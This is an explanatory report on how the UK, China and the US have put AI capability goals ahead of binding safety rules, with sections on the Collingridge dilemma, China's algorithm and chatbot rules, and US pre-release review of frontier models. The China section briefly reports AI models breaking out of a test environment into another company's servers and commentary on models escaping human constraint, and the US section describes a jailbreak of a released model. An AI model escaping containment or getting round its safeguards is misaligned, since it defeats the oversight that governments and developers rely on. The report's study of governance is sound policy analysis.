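# Putting capability goals before safety rules in national AI strategies

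## What does it mean to put capability goals before safety rules?

A national AI strategy describes what a government wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. It usually includes both goals for the country's AI industry and promises about safety, but often only the goals have deadlines.

Britain is a clear case. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government promised to expand the state's computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, and in its *UK Compute Roadmap* it promised more than £1 billion for that expansion. It was less definite about regulation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which announced the government's bills, it had said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) pointed out that this was not a firm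 commitment to a bill. The 2025 plan set a date of spring 2025 for a consultation on the legislation, but no date for the law itself. On 2 December 2026 there was still no timetable for a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Two days earlier, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on common principles first.

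The computing target is a capability goal, meaning a stated aim for what a country's AI should be able to do or how large its AI industry should be. The promised law would be a binding rule, meaning a legal duty that carries a penalty, unlike guidance, a standard or a voluntary commitment. Capability-first sequencing means planning to pursue capability goals now and to adopt, apply or enforce binding safety rules later. The term does not imply that this order is wise or unwise.

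### Four forms of capability-first sequencing

The most orderly way to put capability goals first is to schedule safety rules for a later phase of the plan, as China's 2017 plan did. Because the plan gives dates for the rules, outsiders can check whether the government introduced them.

Britain has so far used voluntary guidance, with legislation to come later. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed this approach in November 2026 and found that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes a system that depends on companies' cooperation with the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests new models.

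A national government can also stop states and localities from regulating AI before it does. This is called pre-emption, and it happens when a national law or order displaces state or local rules. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, The Regulatory Review) gives the example of President Trump's executive order seeking to pre-empt American states' AI rules in the name of competitiveness, a direction already visible in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025. Pre-emption counts as sequencing only if the national government intends to fill the gap with its own rules; otherwise it is deregulation.

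Finally, a government can postpone rules that a legislature has already passed. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act, which had not yet come into full force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that civil society groups feared losing what they had lobbied for. A revision can change what a law requires, when it applies, or both. If only the date changes, the requirements remain law and will take effect on the new date without further action by a later government.

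All four differ from having no intention to regulate. A government that considers existing law sufficient and plans no further rules has not put goals and rules in any order. Outsiders may not be able to see the difference for years, because a government can easily keep an undated promise open. Preparatory work, such as a consultation, a draft clause or a regulator that has started hiring, is better evidence of intent than the promise. Britain has done some of this work. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully cover the wider problems of AI.

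### The Collingridge dilemma, and the remedy that people leave out

Arguments about when to regulate a new technology usually go back to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them and still be able to change the technology, and that both are seldom true at once. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change, but by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

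Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then other technologies had developed around the car, so changing one technology meant changing many others.

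Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge thought people should choose what they can cheaply correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. On this view, people making decisions in a technology's early years are acting under ignorance, because they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them. Collingridge calls a decision "highly corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and can soon be undone.

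A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. When nobody knows what a later remedy would cost, options with low fixed costs are safer. Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of inflexibility. Collingridge studied all of these in cases such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

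Collingridge's indicators apply to capability goals as well as to rules. The 2025 British plan announced a first "AI Growth Zone", an area with easier planning approval and better access to power, at Culham in Oxfordshire. Its data centre was to begin at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. By these indicators, such a site is hard to correct once it is complete, though starting at 100 megawatts leaves open the decision to expand.

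Keeping technologies correctable has drawbacks, however, and Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much correctability to aim for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring for it either. For urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible path may also be the reasonable one. Croy therefore drops the assumption of total ignorance. Forecasters could say much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908, and the effects of most technologies are partly foreseeable. Croy concludes that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue, but that not every option has to be correctable. This advice is weaker than Collingridge's but easier to follow, though it depends on someone collecting early evidence of harm.

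### Pacing, lock-in and the timing of rules

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. A town council that meets once a month may find its pavements full of rental scooters before it has agreed where riders can park them. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a case where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The writer Larry Downes, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), makes the memorable but imprecise claim that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally.

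Solving the pacing problem would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, or vice versa, though people often confuse the two. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it would still not know which law to pass.

Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes too hard to reverse, even if a better one exists. A family that has fitted its kitchen around a gas cooker will probably keep cooking with gas even after it comes to prefer electric. Collingridge called this entrenchment when it happens to technologies. Rules can lock in too. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed early mandates may freeze early assumptions into law. According to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, the authorities in the first days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above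 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The two scholars argue that legislators need not choose between acting now and waiting, because they can amend a rule as they learn. But both scholars concede that rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed.

When a rule applies also matters. Ex ante rules apply before a product is released, and ex post rules respond after harm appears. A hygiene inspection before a restaurant opens is ex ante, and a fine after its customers fall ill is ex post. A country without an AI law can still have other laws that cover AI. In Britain, data protection, equality and consumer law all apply to businesses that use AI. The missing rules are mostly ex ante, and the Commons committee's list of gaps includes safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment.

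### A test for reading a national plan

The answers to four questions show whether a plan puts capability first and how firmly it commits the government to later safety rules. The answers for Britain below draw on the 2025 plan, the January 2026 progress report (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026), and official statements from autumn 2026.

| Question | A firm answer | Britain in December 2026 |
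|---|---|---|
| Which goals have dates? | A quantity and a year | Twentyfold computing capacity by 2030; AI skills for 10 million workers by 2030 |
| Which rules have dates? | The day on which a legal duty begins | None for a dedicated AI law |
| Who must act? | A named body with legal powers and staff | The AI Security Institute has the staff but is not a regulator |
| What event would bring the rules forward? | Something that outsiders can observe | No defined event |

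A plan may set a date for a step that binds nobody. The spring 2025 consultation was one such step, and another is the G20 summit of November 2027, where Burnham hopes to win agreement on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Even if the G20 countries sign the compact, it would bind British developers only once Parliament, or a regulator with the power to do so, had turned it into domestic law.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, has given a good historical reason to ask who must act. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills before 1833, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors.

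The same speech contains the sentence "We will legislate wherever necessary", with no explanation of what would make legislation necessary. A month earlier, a government spokesperson had conceded in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) that the existing framework might not always be enough. Neither statement specifies a trigger for legislation, such as a dangerous ability that the AI Security Institute finds in testing, or a class of incident that obliges ministers to introduce a bill within a set number of months. Without a trigger, each new piece of evidence restarts the argument about when to legislate.

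### Whether the order matters

Putting capability goals first may not matter much. Safety and capability can advance together. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced both £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Rules can even help an industry, because they can make conditions predictable enough for long-term investment, as Carvão and colleagues note. Late rules also sometimes catch up. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson observes that rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, and that control then roughly kept pace with the growth in traffic and industry. Parson adds that this requires an environment that can tolerate the delay without sudden or irreversible damage.

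The reasons to expect the order to matter are mostly political. Parson argues that the benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to particular people, while its harms come later and are spread thinly across everyone. By the time the harms are clear, groups with a stake in the technology have formed and resist control. Carvão and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist George Stigler, that firms with a lot at stake have more reason to try to influence rule-makers than members of the public, who each have little at stake.

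Something similar is already happening in Britain. One year into its plan, the UK government credited five AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It had also created a unit to get data centres built quickly and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million for British AI companies. Regulators were to publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation and report on them every year. Several of these bodies owe their budgets to the growth goal, and a minister who proposed to slow the industry would have to deal with all of them, though they may not oppose a safety law.

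Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Collingridge argued that competition, including between states, helps make a technology hard to redirect because rivals focus on getting ahead on one path and stop looking at others. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that governments now make the Collingridge dilemma worse through their own policies. They restrict trade and technology in the name of national security, which distorts what each country could learn from the others' rules.

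Safety bodies also gain influence. By January 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, so a future bill would have informed supporters inside government. But the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, does not guarantee it access to a new model before release, or any action from the company when the two disagree about whether the model is safe.

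## Did China's plan put capability first, and when did its rules arrive?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan has three steps, ending in 2030, and each includes goals for technology and industry and a goal for rules. The wording below comes from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English.

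| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | "Initial establishment" of laws, regulations and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
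| 2030 | The world's main AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | "More comprehensive" laws and regulations, with a system of ethical norms and policies |

The State Council's plan put capability first, but it also included rules that would become stricter in stages. It called for norms in a few areas while the industry was small, laws once the industry had nearly tripled in size, and a fuller system once it was almost seven times its 2020 size. The plan set numerical targets for the industry but described its goals for rules only in general terms, so almost any set of regulations could count as an "initial establishment".

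The imbalance grew when ministries added detail. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020 the ministry wanted facial recognition to detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes, Chinese speech recognition to average 96% accuracy, and consumer drone stabilisers to be precise to 0.005 degrees. For standards, testing and security, it asked for an "initial framework".

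The law section of the State Council's 2017 plan is headed "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI". It calls for faster work on safety laws for self-driving vehicles and service robots, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology", so safety law was partly a way to get products into use sooner. A separate section covers safety supervision, with accountability for how developers design AI, oversight of how people use it, an early-warning system and tougher discipline for abuse of data. The plan also lists "robot alienation" among the problems to study with other countries. But none of these measures has its own deadline, and the plan is carried out by the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose main business is promoting research.

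### Rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal rules, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had only a marginal role. Towards the end of that period, Communist Party officials began to worry that recommendation algorithms were choosing what citizens read and that deepfakes could pass for real footage.

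The Cyberspace Administration's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required platforms to be more open about their algorithms, let users control personalisation and promote content with "positive energy". Platforms did add a way to switch recommendations off, but other duties, including the one about positive energy, were too vague to enforce. The lasting result was a compulsory register of algorithms. It gave officials practice in dealing with AI companies, and they later adapted it for chatbots.

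China had binding rules for synthetic media before most governments had paid much attention to chatbots. Its regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rules took effect in January 2023 and required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for users of deepfake services.

ChatGPT also persuaded Chinese leaders that their own companies had fallen behind. Growth was weak, US chip export controls had just begun, and youth unemployment would reach 21.3% in June 2023. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration nevertheless published strict draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan call this standard effectively impossible to meet.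 Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and large technology companies lobbied quietly, above all Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month earlier.

The final Interim Measures came out in July 2023 and adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was the second signatory, a mark of influence in China's bureaucracy. A standards body then wrote technical documents with clearer guidance for developers on how to comply. The burden was still heavy, but it did not keep products off the market. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

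Regulators then adopted labelling measures in March 2025. From that September, service providers had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible notice and tags inside the file.

China's earlier AI rules came from government departments, but the Cybersecurity Law is a national law. In October 2025 a spokesman for the legislature described the planned addition on AI as a single article of principle, according to Huanqiu's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The addition would support basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety regulation. The amended law now contains AI provisions, but going by the spokesman's description, the addition sets out work for the state and gives developers no specific duty, so it is not a binding rule.

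Singer and Sheehan argue that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when China seems to be behind. This explains the timing of these rules better than the 2017 timetable, which explains little of it. China issued its algorithm and deepfake rules during a confident period and softened its chatbot rules when it was anxious. Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, confidence has been high but the economy weak, so it is unclear from this pattern whether the party will tighten or loosen control.

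### The general AI law that keeps moving

None of these measures is a general AI law. Each year the State Council lists the bills it intends to send to the legislature's Standing Committee and those it is still preparing. A general AI law's place in these lists is a fair guide to its priority.

In 2024 a draft Artificial Intelligence Law was among the bills in preparation, the National Law Review reported. The State Council's project list for 2025, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, has 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, but no AI law. The Standing Committee still kept the law in its own 2025 plan for preliminary review, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. But Zhao Leji, the committee's chairman, had promised only more research on AI in March 2025. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate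 path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution, at a time when industry wanted growth and rivalry with the United States was sharp.

Zhao promised research again in March 2026. Two months later, the State Council used more urgent language, promising in the preface to its 2026 plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (China IP Law Update, *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*). The plan lists 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, but again no AI law. On the same day, the Standing Committee asked the responsible bodies to get on with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

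The planning agency repeated the promise on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its high-technology department, said the government would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang gave no date for a bill. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

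In 2017, the State Council promised an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025 and a more comprehensive system by 2030, so a general AI law passed in 2029 would still be on time.

Chinese legal scholars also defend the wait on its merits. Chen (2026), in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, interviewed Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who favours "small, fast, agile" rules for particular problems first and one law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that AI differs so much between industries that an early general law would be reduced to vague principles, whereas narrow rules, court cases and local experiments supply material for a better one. Zhi also acknowledges that departmental rules carry less authority than laws, and wants the legislature eventually to give the duties on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment a higher legal rank so that officials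 can enforce them better.

### The industry goals came early

China exceeded its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry. A research institute under the industry ministry put the AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is three times the target and already above the goal for 2030. The growth rate implies roughly 860 billion yuan in 2024, so the industry must have passed 400 billion at least a year before the deadline.

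Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a ministry official again put the core industry's size at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), with more than 6,600 companies. This is probably the 2025 total repeated rather than a sign that growth has stopped. Both figures come from the ministry that promotes the industry or from its own institute, and the totals depend heavily on which companies qualify as "core". Neither figure covers related industries, so they don't show whether China reached the 5 trillion yuan target.

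The government then set new targets. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, as a rallying cry without a plan of action. The State Council published a plan for it the following month. According to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the headline target is for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027, and after that 90%. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 made AI Plus a top national priority while stressing safe and orderly development. The article describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, a much larger claim than 90% penetration for devices and agents. China has some way to go on either version, as Xinhua reports that just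 over 30% of major manufacturers now use AI.

China has returned to the pattern of 2017, with dated percentage targets for AI adoption but no date for the promised law. Standards have moved faster than the law. By August 2026 China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, a vice-minister said in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though standards are not in themselves binding.

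### Early and narrow, or content first?

One could see this record as a success for early, narrow regulation. China had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before ChatGPT was released, and rules for chatbots within eight months afterward. It also kept its rules easy to correct, much as Collingridge advised. The Cyberspace Administration replaced its unworkable draft on generative AI in about three months. A legislature would have needed far longer to undo the same mistake in a general law. The register also proved useful for the technology that followed the one it began with.

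On the less flattering account, the state controlled content early and left the safety of frontier models until late. Singer and Sheehan's evidence mostly supports this. The Cyberspace Administration built the early rules around the flow of information, and its chatbot audits concentrated on answers to politically sensitive questions. Until late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control. Senior scientists with ties to the government then began to talk about catastrophic risks such as loss of human control, but action was slow. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, but months later there was still no clear sign of an institution to run it. Around the turn of 2025, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments and a national AI safety association started work.

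By 2026 officials were discussing these risks openly. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong (2026) argued that governance should speed up while AI is developed and used, and that refusing to develop it was certainly not the answer. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September the minister of state security called for a system to control AI risks to be set up quickly.

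In November, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, a journal that speaks for the party, went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing also complained that international rules take years to negotiate, so governments often address risks only after they have spread widely, at high cost. This is the pacing problem, and the party has no date for its own general AI law.

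The essay's remedies are milder than its diagnosis. A companion piece, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), lists them as leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, drawing safety red lines that nobody may cross, and keeping AI under human control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, it adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

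The two accounts give the same dates but define safety differently. "Content control" is too narrow a description of the early rules, because deepfake labels protect people from fraud as well as protecting the party from rumours, and users benefit from being able to turn off recommendations. But only the content-first account explains any lack of similar rules for dangerous capabilities. Between 2022 and 2023, Chinese regulators showed that they could impose duties on a new technology within months and build a register to support them, so their priorities would explain such a gap better than slowness would. In the regulators' defence, evidence on frontier risks was thin in 2022, and a hasty rule might have been as unworkable as the April 2023 draft, but this defence has weakened each year since.

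The general law will be the best test, particularly if it requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and lets a regulator stop a model that fails. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are freer flows of data and computing power, stronger registration and safety assessment, clear liability, and a Chinese role in global governance. A test for loss of control could fit under safety assessment, but Zhi does not mention one. Zhi says the shortage of rules on the flow of data and computing power holds the industry back most.

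## How did the United States put AI rules behind the race, and what followed?

Unlike China's 2017 plan, which promised laws, the American plan of July 2025 promised hardly any. Yet less than eleven months after publishing it, the US government made an American company withdraw its two most advanced models.

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's order had required developers to test their most powerful models for safety and share the results with the government. Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order contained only two main kinds of regulation,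 both small compared with what the Trump administration has since put together. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

### A race with no finishing line

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in its title. In the plan's opening statement, Trump wrote that national security required the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration added on a web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. By that reasoning, a government that stops to write rules first may end up following someone else's. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identified China as the rival.

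The plan has three pillars. Under the first, on innovation, agencies are to repeal rules that hold AI back, support open models and speed up adoption in industry, government and the armed forces. The second, on infrastructure, offers data centres faster permits, federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews. The third, on diplomacy and security, mostly involves selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

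The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House told the Office of Management and Budget to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, to check whether they burdened innovation too heavily.

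The phrase "at this early stage" leaves room for rules later, but the White House named no date or event that would end that stage. Britain and China attached amounts and years to their main goals, but the American goal is to stay ahead, so the country never reaches a point where the goal is met and it can turn to safety. The closest thing to a promise of later rules is a remark that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The plan barely counts as capability-first sequencing because it gives so little sign that rules would follow.

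The plan does include safety work. The White House conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed a research programme on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and resistance to attack. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate how useful frontier models would be for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was to do this in partnership with developers, but the White House gave it no power to compel them to take part.

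The plan is stricter about biosecurity. It would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the White House wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The White House was therefore willing to propose a binding rule against a risk that AI might worsen, but the rule would apply to biology laboratories, not AI developers.

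### Stopping the states from going first

Some states were already writing AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Three weeks later, the Action Plan tried to influence states through funding instead. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to give less where those rules might make the funding less effective. The White House also wrote that it should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", but did not explain which laws were prudent.

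On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that went further. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants to press states to stop enforcing them, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they stand unless Congress, a court or an agency acting under an existing statute displaces them.

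California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

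New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. The act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Developers' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027.

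These rules are binding, and they came from the state governments that Washington was trying to hold back. They are modest, since neither state can use them to block a release. The companies disagree about what should happen to the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes an OpenAI proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill into federal law and then pre-empt the states. According to 高, Anthropic opposed any federal law that would override state safety laws without a replacement at least as strong.

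### The turn of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Support grew that spring for reviewing models before release, even inside the administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them like new drugs, according to a contributor to the law and policy site Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over worries that it would slow American firms in the race with China. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30.

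The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a two-part system. The first part is a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The second part is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

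Because the test measures only cyber ability, the order would miss a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

Ten days later, the government turned to a stronger power, export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government's directive came only three days after the launch, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts its arrival at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The Commerce Department used the controls to bar every foreign national from both models, even those living in the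 United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the method had turned up only minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government published no evidence that would allow others to check its account. The company also said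 that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process.

Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that the department had examined "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong users, and found the safeguards appropriate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

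In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Sobhan reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the release with about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default", because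 it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

### Licensing in all but name?

Conner argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does, because the government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. On this view, OpenAI's consent meant little because it came two weeks after the company saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner repeated the argument that October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, and listed what outsiders still could not find out, including which models the system covers, who has seen the framework and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

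The administration says it has refused to stifle innovation and is working with industry on a new national security problem. In the preamble to the June order, Trump attributed the growth of American AI to the removal of Biden's constraints and presented early access as cooperation. The order and the June controls are also legally separate. The order's clause against licensing applies only to the section that sets up the framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore stop a model without contradicting the order's wording.

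A second contributor to Just Security argued on 8 June that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Four days later, the Commerce Department relied on existing export-control authority. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the department did not first have to defend a general licensing system in court. This supports Conner's view of the practical effect. The evidence for a permanent system is more limited, consisting of one directive, one request and a framework that outsiders cannot read.

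In early August the White House said its framework for testing AI models was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On 4 August officials discussed the framework privately with more than ten companies. Five Democratic senators asked what standards the government was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

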